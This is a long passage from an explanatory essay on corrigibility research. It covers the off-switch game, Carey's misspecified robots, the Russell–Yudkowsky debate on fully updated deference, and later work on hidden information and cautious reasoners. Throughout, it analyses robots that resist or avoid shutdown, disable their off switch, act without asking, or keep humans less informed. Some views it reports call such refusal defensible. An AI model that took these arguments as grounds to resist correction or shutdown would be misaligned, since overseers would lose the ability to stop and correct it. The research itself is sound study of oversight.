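Milli and colleagues had already proposed a way for a robot to notice that its model is wrong. The general idea, which they call *policy mixing*, is that the robot follows orders blindly some of the time and acts on its own estimate the rest, with the share of blind obedience shrinking to zero over time. Its long-run reward is as high as if it had relied on its own estimate from the start.

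The test uses a simple version of this, in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period. For each order, it also works out what it would have done if that order were the only one it had ever seen. A robot with the right features should nearly always have picked the action the human ordered, because some set of weights usually makes that action look best. If its choices often differ from the orders, the robot probably lacks a feature that matters, and it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate. Milli and colleagues simulated this with a trial period of ten orders. Robots with missing features did better with the test than without it, and robots with the right features did equally well either way.

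In the hotel example, the assistant that compares hotels only by price and distance cannot explain why Alice would choose the one exactly halfway between two others. If she does so on three of ten trips because that hotel has a lift, the assistant's predictions match 70 per cent of her orders, and it should keep obeying. But the test detects only orders that no set of weights could explain, so it would miss the broken ankle. A taste for sea views explains her order for the room with the sea view, so the assistant would count that order as one it had predicted.

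Carey's counterexample shows that a robot can pass the trial period perfectly and still be dangerous. A human repeatedly chooses between a better action and a worse one. Through a programming error, the robot's model treats the two as a single action, so the robot predicts the human's choice correctly in every round of the trial. When it then starts acting on its own judgement, it chooses that single action and performs the worse one every round, with no limit on the losses. If the better action is shutting down, the robot permanently ignores shutdown orders.

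The test checks for missing features, so it misses the robot's error in how it categorizes actions. The robot records its predictions using the same categories, so the error never shows up in its score. Carey concludes that a system that guards against some forms of misspecification remains incorrigible with respect to the others.

### A small module that works when the rest does not

A shutdown button can work only if some part of the system works, and Carey wants that part to be as small as possible. He proposes a shutdown module simple enough for programmers to verify its code rigorously. The module would stop the robot even if they had made large mistakes elsewhere. He reads Soares and colleagues as wanting the button for a similar purpose, as a last resort when a robot has understood its programmers' suggestion and refused it.

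The module places three requirements on the rest of the robot, which must hold even when the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong:

- the module can override the robot's actions
- the robot has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module
- the robot has some small incentive to keep it

Hard-coded shutdown meets the first requirement in Carey's games, but the free detour shows why that is not enough. The two versions of indifference show why even a small incentive matters, since a robot that would lose 0.01 by avoiding the button stayed within reach of it. Researchers still lack a way to guarantee that small loss whatever errors the programmers have made. MIRI hoped that researchers could achieve this by dividing an AI system into modules, and called for a model of an agent that remains corrigible when its other components are faulty.

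Carey specifies what such a system should do but doesn't design one, though he concludes that it seems "quite feasible" to describe one within the CIRL framework of assistance games. He therefore objects to relying on uncertainty as the only safeguard, but accepts a robot that learns its goal from people as long as it also has a separate way to be stopped.

### Changing the game's other assumptions

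*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, changes the rules of the off-switch game but keeps the robot's reasoning correct. It relaxes the assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that the robot loses nothing by asking her.

The post's example of a longer game has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better by doing nothing for the rest of the round and then proposing the other action, which could earn up to 99. The robot learned from the order only that its first proposal was bad, because "shut down" was the human's only way of saying no. The post fixes this by letting her say "wait" as well. If she says "shut down" when she could have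 said "wait", the robot can infer that nothing else is worth trying, so it has no reason to stay on.

Human error also becomes more of a problem in long games. A person might wrongly reject a good plan 10 per cent of the time, and would probably do worse with a plan of many steps. The robot may then disregard her orders, as it does in the one-round game when she errs too often. Designers could hide the problem by making the robot believe that she never errs. This misspecified model would keep the robot obedient, but whenever she approved a subtly harmful plan by mistake, the robot would conclude that she wanted the harm.

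The post suggests asking people to judge only small, simple steps, which multiplies the number of questions. In its example, a household robot asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. A robot that takes the human's time into account will skip some of these questions and act without permission. The post says such a robot may be more desirable than one that always asks, but is not clearly corrigible.

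They find some reassurance in the fact that a robot that declines to shut down typically waits or asks again, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Carey's faulty robot is less reassuring because it goes ahead with the action the human tried to stop.

One reply to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that the problem is a robot that misunderstands human irrationality, not the irrationality itself. If the robot knows exactly how people err, and its prior covers enough possible values, their errors do little harm. The reply also questions whether people can always judge small steps safely. Someone asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection, for example, could inspect each one and have no idea what the whole message would do.

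The reply also says that an assistance game lets people correct the robot's beliefs about its goal, but not how it forms those beliefs. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection to relying on uncertainty. Another comment gives the example of a robot convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user begs for chocolate, the robot may decide that a cognitive bias prevents him from admitting that he loves vanilla.

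### Whether a wide enough prior avoids the problem

The natural defence is that these robots consider too few possibilities. Russell made this argument in reply to a related MIRI objection, as reported in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He says that an AI could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero.

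Carey's own game shows how this defence could work. His robot considers only two values for θ, 0 and 1. Suppose it also considers −1 and assigns all three equal probability. Under the faulty formula, θ = −1 makes the risky task worth 2 − 52 = −50, so the robot can now represent the true loss. If it thinks the human gives the wrong order 1 per cent of the time, her order to do the safe task raises the probability of −1 from a third to about 98 per cent. The robot then obeys, even though its formula still has the wrong sign.

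Including the possibility is not always enough. If the robot initially gives −1 a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same order raises that to only about 1 per cent, and the robot does the risky task anyway. A second order would persuade the robot if it treats the human's mistakes as independent, but she may not have time to give one.

The programmers would also have to include the right possibility without knowing which error they had made. Adding values of θ would not help the robot that confuses two actions, because its error lies in another part of its model. Carey grants that the Berkeley theorems apply if the prior and the reward function contain no errors. He argues that meeting this condition in practice would require a robot that was uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

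Designers would therefore have to use shortcuts. Those shortcuts would need to be free of bugs and to let the robot learn whatever matters in every future situation where its goal might be wrong. Carey writes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless designers can meet both conditions.

The replies to the 2022 post mention partial remedies, such as including many different models, using models that can grow more complex as data arrive, and updating more cautiously. One of the post's writers preferred methods that tolerate errors in the model of the human, because removing every error seemed impossible without simulating a whole mind.

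Hadfield-Menell largely agreed with Carey about the practical difficulty. He told Filan in 2021 that the inference methods of the time could not track the kinds of uncertainty he would want in a truly advanced system. He took this as a reason to invest heavily in better ways of estimating uncertainty, especially about what people want.

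## The argument over a robot that has learned all it can, 2017 to 2022

Carey's faulty robot resisted shutdown because its programmers had made a mistake. A robot built without mistakes might also stop deferring if it could learn what people want without leaving them in charge of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility at the end of their 2017 paper. In their game, the robot can learn the value of its plan only from the human's decision about the switch, which they call an important limitation.

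Whether a robot with another source of information gains by disabling the switch depends on what that source adds. The hotel assistant thinks a booking is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, so asking her is worth 18 if she never errs. Suppose it could instead lock her out of the switch and read her old travel reviews, which reveal exactly what the booking is worth to her. It would then book only if the hotel was good for her, which is also worth 18. The reviews add nothing because her veto already prevents every bad booking.

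Small changes to the example make the reviews worth more than asking Alice. If she gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, asking her is worth 16.7, while the reviews are still worth 18. If there is a second hotel, whose value the assistant also puts anywhere between −40 and 60, independently of the first, the reviews let it pick the better of the two, or neither, which is worth 28.8. Proposing one hotel to Alice is still worth only 18, even if she never errs, because the game ends when she presses the switch.

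Even then, the assistant could read the reviews and leave the switch alone. It gains from locking Alice out only if she might switch it off before it finishes reading or overrule its conclusions. The debate that followed was about a robot in that position, with people already coming to switch it off.

### Five policies and a sixth

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who co-wrote "Corrigibility", set out the general problem in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an encyclopedia entry that describes the state of research as of 2017. A robot has *fully updated* once it has learned everything it can about its goal. Yudkowsky claims that a robot that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring at that point, and may plan to stop well before then.

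The entry begins with the strongest argument for making a robot uncertain about its goal. People shut a machine down when they think it has the wrong goal and they know better. Ideally, the machine would accept shutdown for the same reason. Suppose a robot gives each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, a one-in-three chance of being the true one. No outcome is close to best for all three. The robot believes that people know which one is true, and that they would score fairly well on it if left to themselves.

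The robot starts to favour U₁ and acts on it. Then it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button and infers that U₁ was wrong. U₂ and U₃ now have a 50 per cent chance each. Yudkowsky gives the robot five policies:

1. Carry on with U₁.
2. Switch to U₂.
3. Switch to U₃.
4. Pursue the average of U₂ and U₃.
5. Shut down, and let people pursue what they want.

Write m for the best outcome the robot can reach by pursuing the average, v₂ for what people would bring about if U₂ were true, and v₃ for what they would bring about if U₃ were true. The robot prefers shutdown when

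½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃).

The left side is low when the two functions conflict, because a single plan has to serve both. The right side can be higher even if people are less capable than the robot, because they would pursue the true function. Suppose the robot could score 100 on either function and 0 on the other, or compromise and score 50 on each. People would score 60 on whichever function is true.

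| Policy | If U₂ is true | If U₃ is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Carry on with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 3. Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 4. Compromise | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5. Shut down | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 6. Avoid shutdown, learn, then act | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Shutdown is the best of the first five. If ten equally likely functions remained instead of two, a compromise would score only 10, and shutdown would be better if people could score more than that. A robot that considers a wide range of goals should therefore be more willing to shut down. Yudkowsky's exception is a robot that thinks the true goal is either paperclips or staples. It would fill half the universe with each instead of shutting down, because that compromise would score higher than anything people are likely to do.

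The sixth policy changes the result. The robot avoids shutdown, gathers all the evidence it can about which function is true, and then pursues that one. It scores 95 because the delay takes off 5 points. Under the fifth policy, people had an advantage only because they knew something the robot didn't, and the robot can remove that advantage by learning it.

Good's theorem on free information was the reason for the robot to defer in the off-switch game, where the information came from the human's decision about the switch. Here the information comes from watching people, which the robot can no longer do once it shuts down, so the same theorem gives it a reason to stay on.

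### Hiding the answer from the robot

Designers might try to block the sixth policy by making the robot believe that it can never learn which function is true. Yudkowsky replies in the Arbital entry that this removes the robot's reason for shutting down. The robot accepted shutdown because it expected people to act differently depending on whether U₂ or U₃ was true. If they do, the robot can observe their behaviour as evidence of which function is true.

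If people instead behave the same way in both cases, their behaviour reveals nothing about which case holds. The robot will then leave matters to them only if what they do serves both U₂ and U₃ well enough, and a more capable robot can probably find a better compromise between the two. For example, if people scored 40 on each function and the robot's own compromise scored 50 on each, the robot would not leave matters to them.

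If no observation could ever settle the question, the robot would have nothing to learn from people and would pursue the average, like the assistant that cannot ask Alice. It would act as if its designers had given it one fixed utility function.

This leaves one gap, because people could in principle wait until the robot is off, and can no longer watch them, before acting on what they know. But they would also have to hide from it all other evidence of what they want, including anything they had already said, written or bought. That would be hard with a robot whose job is to help them.

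### Acting now on what it will learn later

Yudkowsky argues that even a robot that still knows little isn't safe if it can predict that it will learn more. It can't predict whether it will settle on U₂ or U₃, because if it could, it would already favour that one. But it can predict that it will settle on one of them and then do better than people would, and it would forfeit that by shutting down today. The table compares the policies before the robot has learned anything more, and the sixth already does best. Similarly, if the walker in the first section means to check the sky before she sets out, she doesn't give her umbrella away the night before.

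Yudkowsky takes this further by considering T, the utility function the robot would have after seeing all the evidence it could collect. If its designers can predict that it would then want to run the world without human interference, a sufficiently capable robot can predict this too, and a good Bayesian acts now on what it expects to believe later. Yudkowsky thinks this would require only the reasoning ability of a capable human, and perhaps less. The robot would then be as willing to accept correction as one that had T from the start. It would also resist changes to the rule it learns by, as Soares and colleagues had warned.

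That comparison is too strong for a robot that still has a lot to learn. A robot that already had T would pursue it at once, but the uncertain robot has to observe and ask questions first, and it may need people's cooperation to get answers. This gives people time to notice a problem, though the robot has a reason not to let them use that time to shut it down.

### Three assumptions behind the sixth policy

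The score of 95 holds only if the robot loses little by learning what people want. If learning lowered the score by more than 40, shutdown would score higher. Learning mainly takes time, and a long-lived robot has plenty of it. For a robot that expects to work for 20 years, a month of study takes up 1/240 of its working life, so the month is worthwhile if it improves the rest by about 0.4 per cent. Such a robot would study people carefully before doing anything drastic, which is good for them, but it would also have a strong reason to stay on while it did so.

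The robot must also be able to avoid shutdown. If a failed attempt does no harm, the robot should resist whenever it has any chance of success. If a failed attempt ends in a struggle that does lasting damage and leaves a score of 20, the robot should resist only if its chance of success is above 40/75, or about 53 per cent. A weak robot should therefore give in, but Yudkowsky makes his claim only about sufficiently advanced robots.

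The score of 60 depends on a third assumption, that people carry on without the robot after shutting it down. But they might repair it and switch it on again. Suppose they can do this quickly, and the repaired robot would score 99 on whatever people want. If the original robot's final goal T is the same as theirs, shutdown is now worth 99 to it and beats the sixth policy. If T differs from what people want, the repaired robot will pursue something the original values much less, so the original still has a reason to resist shutdown. That reason is strongest when T is furthest from what people want, which is also when the robot most needs repair.

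Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrated this with a robot that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. People argue that it should shut down because they would fill the universe with things they love, which would at least be the right colour. The robot asks for their favourite colour, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. It learned the right colour by consulting people, but it was never uncertain about whether to make paperclips.

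### Russell's replies and Yudkowsky's answers

Alexander's post appeared in October 2022, along with replies from Russell and answers from Yudkowsky. Their exchange covered what would happen if somebody could give a trained neural network such a goal, and the separate problem of whether anyone knows how.

Alexander had argued that building a robot to infer people's preferences only moves the problem up a level, because somebody still has to get the rules of inference right the first time. Russell compared the task to finding the square root of a number with a trillion digits. Nobody can guess the answer, but a programmer can write an algorithm and prove it correct. Russell said Alexander's standard would imply that computer science had never made any progress.

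Yudkowsky conceded that a rule that could learn everything people want would almost certainly be much simpler than a full description of what they want, so looking for one is progress. But he didn't think anyone knew such a rule. The comparison with square roots is weakest when it comes to proof, because anyone can check a square root by squaring it, but there is no similar way to check what a person wants.

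Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect rule would solve a different problem. It would produce what he calls a *sovereign*, an AI good enough that people can let it act on its own judgement and never need to stop it, rather than a robot that people *could* stop. If the programmers had left out a line of code, an AI built with this rule would not let them add it later.

Russell also objected that the MIRI argument ignored how a Bayesian robot learns. The robot begins with a weak prior, P₀(U), spread over many possible utility functions, and its belief, Pₜ(U), converges as evidence comes in. If it could learn nothing more, it might maximise average utility under that belief, but while it can still learn, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. It should never become certain of something false unless its prior ruled out the truth, as in the previous section.

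Yudkowsky answered that the robot doesn't need to be certain before it stops exploring. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its doubts, or when gathering that evidence would take more resources than it is worth. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. It can also predict that it will reach this point, and will protect itself until then.

A robot with a broad prior can converge on the truth but isn't guaranteed to. Rohin Shah's *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible* describes how the book proposes to build such a prior. The robot starts with fairly simple hypotheses about what people want and adds more complex ones when the simple ones explain the data poorly. It might eventually fall back on a universal prior, which covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Shah thinks this could work in principle but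 may require too much computation.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that even a robot with such a prior has to interpret people's behaviour through another assumption, which its designers may get wrong. Neth later made a related objection to the off-switch game, that a robot may value learning but not be guaranteed to learn what people actually prefer.

### Asking permission to keep watching

In his most direct reply, Russell used the off-switch game itself, treating the sixth policy as a proposal to "do nothing, keep observing". By the 2017 theorem, the robot should announce this plan and let people decide, unless it already knows what they will say. They might refuse, because a robot that does nothing can still use up scarce resources or block a train track. If observing is certain to be harmless, Russell asked, "what's the issue?" Otherwise, the robot has a reason to let people stop it.

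This reply shows that the table is missing something. When Yudkowsky's robot saw its programmers approaching, it learned only that U₁ was wrong. But if it now offers to do nothing except watch, and they still reach for the switch, that suggests they don't want it to stay on at all.

A numerical example shows how far the reply holds. In the table, staying on to learn is worth 35 more than shutting down. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure of this, but sees a 10 per cent chance that staying on would be 100 worse. If it stays on regardless of what people do, it expects to gain 0.9 × 35 − 0.1 × 100 = 21.5 compared with shutting down. If it lets people decide, and they never make mistakes, it expects to gain 0.9 × 35 = 31.5. It should therefore leave the switch alone, even if people make the wrong choice up to about 24 per cent of the time.

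But like the hotel assistant, the robot tolerates fewer mistakes as its doubt shrinks. Once it estimates only a 1 per cent chance that staying on would be harmful, it will bypass anyone who errs more than about 2.8 per cent of the time. Russell's reply works as long as the robot still sees a significant chance that its own presence is harmful.

The theorem also assumes that people choose correctly by the standard the robot is trying to meet. For the paperclip robot, that standard is T, the number of paperclips in the right colour. People who switch it off are choosing correctly by their own standard, but the robot judges them by T and will see a serious mistake. The 2017 paper shows that a confident robot has no reason to defer to people who make such mistakes.

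### An error of one part in a thousand

Alexander had written that the same argument applied even if the robot's final goal differed from people's by only 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent. Russell didn't find this alarming. He considered a prior that excludes the true utility function, U\*, but includes another, U′, that is 0.1 per cent different, meaning that if the robot maximised U′, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had under U\*. That would probably be much better than anything they could achieve unaided.

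Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get that close. He expected that any rule people know how to state would settle on a goal far from human values, and said that a machine maximising this goal would "destroy all human value".

They measured the error in different ways. Russell measured it by the result, so a small error was harmless by definition. But two utility functions can agree on almost everything and still lead to very different results, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything its function leaves out. Suppose the hotel assistant has learned 19 of the 20 things Alice cares about, missing only the price. It will book the finest suite in the city and empty her bank account. Designers who check their robot's goal item by item could therefore find the goal nearly perfect and still be badly wrong about what the robot will do.

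This example shows that a small omission *can* be disastrous. Yudkowsky made the much stronger claim that every rule people know how to state would end in disaster, and he gave no proof of it in the exchange. What people say and do also provides a lot of evidence about some of their preferences. A robot that learned from this evidence would have to misread an enormous amount of it to conclude that people don't mind being killed.

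Alexander declined to judge between them, but suggested that they disagreed about whether an AI could end up with an uncorrectable, wrong model of what people want. In his view, everything Russell wrote made sense if this couldn't happen, and everything Yudkowsky wrote made sense if it could.

### A robot that is right to refuse

Defenders of assistance games can also accept every row of the table and question whether anything is wrong with the sixth policy. Suppose the true human utility function is among the robot's candidates. If the robot is right that staying on would serve that function better, then it ought to stay on by people's own standard. If it is wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake, which more capable robots should make less often. On this view, the danger comes from leaving the truth out of the prior or reasoning badly about the evidence, and fully updated deference is not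 a separate problem.

Shah reached much the same conclusion. He argues that a robot with correct beliefs and nothing left to learn already knows that people like to be happy and don't like to be killed, so it should produce good outcomes when it acts on that knowledge. Shah thinks Yudkowsky's argument is worrying only if designers can't give the robot even a reasonable prior, which he calls "quite a strong claim".

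Shah also pointed out that the off-switch game ends as soon as the human decides, whereas a real robot would keep interacting with people. A robot confident that doing nothing is safe might disable its button, do nothing, and watch people until it understood why they had wanted to press it. Shah didn't think this was ideal, but said it was "not obviously bad", since the robot would sit idle until it knew how to be useful. A well-aligned assistant may even be right to refuse a shutdown order, as the self-driving car is when a toddler presses its button in traffic.

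The weak point in this defence is the idea of an ordinary mistake. A more capable robot will have fewer false beliefs about the world, but its designers decide what it counts as evidence about its goal. The paperclip robot makes no mistake by its own standard, and more intelligence would only make it better at making paperclips. Designers also can't assume that a robot's judgement about its own goal will improve as fast as its other abilities. Companies competing to build useful machines may favour machines that get the most done over machines that know when they are unsure.

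People near the switch also can't easily tell which kind of robot they have. A robot will disable its button whether it has correctly judged that it should stay on or has settled on the wrong goal. In either case, it could sincerely say it was acting on its best estimate of what they want. People could trust its refusal only if they knew its learning had gone well, and then they would have little need for the switch.

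### What each side wants from uncertainty

Russell and Yudkowsky both think that a robot with a fixed, known goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off, and that writing a rule for learning human values is more realistic than listing them all. They also agree that people could safely leave a robot running if it had learned those values correctly. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky writes that designers could probably make such a robot cautious just by telling it true facts, such as that the universe is fragile and that it would do better to wait another month before trying anything large.

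Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how close a rule that people can write would come to this, and so about what uncertainty has to achieve. Russell sees the robot's willingness to accept shutdown as a result of good learning. Yudkowsky wants a robot that accepts shutdown even when its learning has gone wrong, so that its designers don't have to solve the learning problem on the first attempt. His argument shows that uncertainty about the goal doesn't provide this once the robot can resolve its doubts some other way. It doesn't show that the learning must fail, or how soon a robot would run out of useful things to learn. If that took a long time, researchers could use the time to improve the robot's understanding of people, provided the robot still let them make changes.

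Yudkowsky also says that a robot would accept shutdown for the reason people have in mind only if, when it saw them reach for the switch, it concluded that its own judgement would still be worse than theirs after it had taken everything into account, including this fact. An ordinary reasoner can't keep that belief, because if it learns that its judgement is faulty, it corrects for the fault and trusts the corrected judgement.

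Yudkowsky compared this to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. A man must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He will die in one of the two cities, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that he will choose that one. As soon as he decides to flee, he has a reason to stay, and vice versa. The robot would have to distrust all its conclusions in this way, except that it should shut down. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent the puzzle well, but Yudkowsky wasn't sure that any of them would yield reasoning that designers could adapt for a robot.

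## Hidden information and robots that are not ideal reasoners, 2024 to 2026

Russell and Yudkowsky argued about a robot that could learn what people want without leaving them in charge of the switch. For a robot that is still unsure and can learn only from a person's answer, the 2017 theorem also assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision, that the robot reasons ideally and can trust what it learns from her, and that somebody can build a robot with the goal that the model gives it. Later work has questioned all three assumptions.

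### A human who sees only part of the situation

In the hotel example, Alice knew what the booking was worth to her, and the assistant knew nothing relevant that she didn't. A capable AI may often know more than the people overseeing it, because it works faster or has access to more sensors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell (2024), models such differences in knowledge. Chance picks a state of the world, and the human and the assistant each observe only part of it. The rest follows the 2017 game, and the human never makes an error of reasoning.

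In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and the assistant has obtained code for the job. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The code is either legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

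| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer that runs version 1.0. Legacy code on version 2.0 just fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0 she faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, which averages 2, so she agrees. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average.

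The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well. The improvement comes when she has version 1.0 and the assistant has legacy code, because if asked, she would have refused a good action that she couldn't be sure wouldn't cause a crash. A faultless human's veto stops only bad actions in the 2017 game, but here she would stop a good one despite reasoning perfectly from what she knows.

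Under the better policy, she can also infer from the assistant's question that the code is modern, so Garber and colleagues describe deferring as a form of implicit communication. But in this example, someone who ignored that information would make the same choices, and the assistant's best policy would be the same.

If the assistant could say which kind of code it had, she would approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones. That is worth 2, and the assistant could go back to always asking. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, or has observed nothing that would add to what the human knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always defers. The 2017 game is an example, because the robot there has no private information. Similarly, if the human can tell the assistant everything she has observed,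 or her observations add nothing to its own, the assistant never needs to defer.

### When more information makes the assistant ask less

Most real cases fall between these extremes. One might expect the assistant to defer more as the human learns more. Extra information can't lower the payoff that the two expect if both play their best policies, which extends the theorem on free information to a pair of players. But it can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with three versions of the operating system and two new types of code, again with all combinations equally likely:

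| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, she approves the code on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise. The assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, she should also approve on version 1.1, because type B code is worth 3 there. But if the assistant also asked about type A code, she would approve it on version 1.1, where it does harm, and refuse it on version 1.0, where it helps. So the assistant runs type A code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 8/6. Always asking would now average 7/6, which is better than before but no longer the best policy.

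Giving the assistant less information can also backfire by making it ask less often. In another example, an assistant can fix the bugs in a programmer's code, but the fix may introduce new ones. If it can see whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks first when there are few or some. When there are many, it goes ahead without asking, because the fix is worth making whether the programmer is a novice or an expert. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few.

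Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that may observe any of three things. If it can't send messages, it always defers. If it can send one of two messages, one optimal policy is to defer after two of the observations, using the message to tell the human which one it made, and to act without permission after the third. The first two observations can be arbitrarily rare, so the assistant may almost never defer. With the payoffs as printed, always deferring does equally well, but raising one payoff by half breaks the tie.

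Garber and colleagues worry about these policies, even though they all give people the highest payoff available, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. The assistant's decision to act alone also depends on its estimates. If the harm from running legacy code on version 2.0 were more than 3 instead of 1, the right policy would be to discard legacy code without asking. An assistant that underestimated this harm would run the code anyway, without giving anyone a chance to stop it. Telling the human everything would prevent this, but that gets harder as the assistant comes to know more than a person can take in.

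The results show only what can happen in a game with one round, a rational human and no penalty for asking her. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such payoffs arise in practice. They also find that giving the human more information can lower the payoff if she ignores what the assistant's question reveals, so the assistant might have a reason to keep her less informed.

### Robots that would rather not know

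Neth argues that a robot might not value a person's answer, because Good's theorem applies only to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update correctly.

Some decision rules give extra weight to bad outcomes. One is *risk-weighted expected utility*, which the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Ordinary expected utility sets r(p) = p. A more cautious agent might use r(p) = p².

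The walker from the first section shows how this rule can make someone decline free information. If she takes her umbrella without looking at the sky, she gets at least 6, and has a 70 per cent chance of 8. Under the cautious rule this is worth

6 + 0.7² × 2 = 6.98.

If she looks first, she will leave the umbrella at home under a clear sky, which gives her a 6 per cent chance of getting wet and scoring 0. She has a 94 per cent chance of at least 6, a 70 per cent chance of at least 8 and a 56 per cent chance of 10, so looking is worth

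0.94² × 6 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.56² × 2 = 6.91.

She therefore prefers not to look, although looking raises her ordinary expected utility from 7.40 to 8.16. For her, the small risk of misleading evidence outweighs the possible gain from good evidence.

An agent may also lack precise probabilities. Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth 30 or −10 to Alice, so booking it is worth 10 on average. Her assistant can ask her only through a translator, who either always translates correctly or always swaps yes and no. The assistant has no idea which, and it judges each option by the worst probability it can't rule out. Once it hears an answer, the chance that she wants the hotel could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Booking would then look as bad as −10, so the assistant would do nothing and get 0. Because booking without asking is worth 10, it prefers to book before it hears anything.

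Neth also thinks that an advanced AI should doubt its own updating. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction. The assistant that is 90 per cent sure Alice wants the hotel gains only 0.5 from her answer. If it sees a 2 per cent chance of concluding the opposite of what she meant, it expects to do better by booking without listening. Any such doubt, however small, will make an agent refuse free information in some situation.

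The 2017 theorem's central case still holds as long as Alice never errs and her decision takes effect automatically. Deferring is then at least as good as booking or doing nothing, whatever the hotel is worth, so a cautious robot, a robot with vague probabilities and a robot that distrusts its own updating should all defer.

The decision rule starts to matter when Alice can err, but a cautious robot won't always bypass her. Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth 20 or −20, and she answers wrongly one time in five. Asking has an ordinary expected utility of 0.4 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 6. Under the walker's cautious rule, asking is worth −0.6 and booking outright is worth −10, so the assistant does nothing, which makes it useless but not hard to stop. Caution is more worrying in a robot that thinks inaction is the dangerous choice, such as one holding back a flood. Its worst case is a mistaken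 shutdown, which it has a strong reason to prevent.

### Listening without obeying

Even a robot that values learning may not defer. Neth returns to the assistant that is 90 per cent sure and supposes that Alice's answer is misleading 2 per cent of the time. If she says no, the assistant calculates a chance of about 16 per cent that she wants the hotel after all. Booking is worth 45 to her on average if she wants it and −5 if she doesn't, so it still has an expected value of about 2.8, and the assistant would book whatever she said.

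Good's theorem holds here, because the assistant loses nothing by listening. But if it defers, it can't book after a no, so deferring is worth 39.7, while listening and then deciding is worth 40. Neth shows that the 2017 paper's analogy between deferring and free information fails when a signal can mislead, because a robot can value what people tell it and still not let them decide.

The numbers follow from the limit on human error that the 2017 paper had already derived in another form. Neth adds that the robot's uncertainty was originally meant to let designers rely on its deference, because they couldn't write down the right reward function. If deference depends on the robot's prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. They also can't easily make the robot ignore the possibility of misleading answers. People lie, deceive themselves and bargain, and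 a robot that didn't allow for this would do badly at many real tasks.

Neth argues that even if such failures are rare, a single one could be irreversible. In an example adapted from Russell's book, a robot confident in a plan to stop climate change carries it out without asking and permanently turns the sky orange. Neth also sees no good reason to expect failures to be very rare, but doesn't estimate how often they would occur. The argument undermines a claim of *proof* that robots will always defer, but it doesn't show that a robot with a sensible prior would often refuse.

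A robot can also fail to learn in time even when the human makes no mistakes. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that could become either of two shapes. The person wants the first shape, which requires her to put the next block at the side. The second shape would allow a block at the side or on top. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone, so it considers a block at the side twice as likely if she wants the first shape as if she wants the second. If it starts 70 per cent sure that she wants the second, her move lowers that only to about 54 per cent. It then completes the wrong shape, and she has no move that would prevent this.

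The paper's remedy is to have the robot assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she wanted the second shape, she would do better to put the block on top, because that would be unambiguous. So when she puts the block at the side, the robot infers that she wants the first shape.

### Whether anyone can install the goal

Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to one. Both models of the off switch face the same difficulty. The 2015 model requires a utility function to which programmers can add a correction term, and the 2017 model requires a robot that maximises a human's utility and has a suitable prior over it. Developers build deep-learning systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural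 network so that its outputs score better on some measure. Alexander wrote in the 2022 Astral Codex Ten post that this process has no natural place to insert uncertainty about human values, or any other chosen concept.

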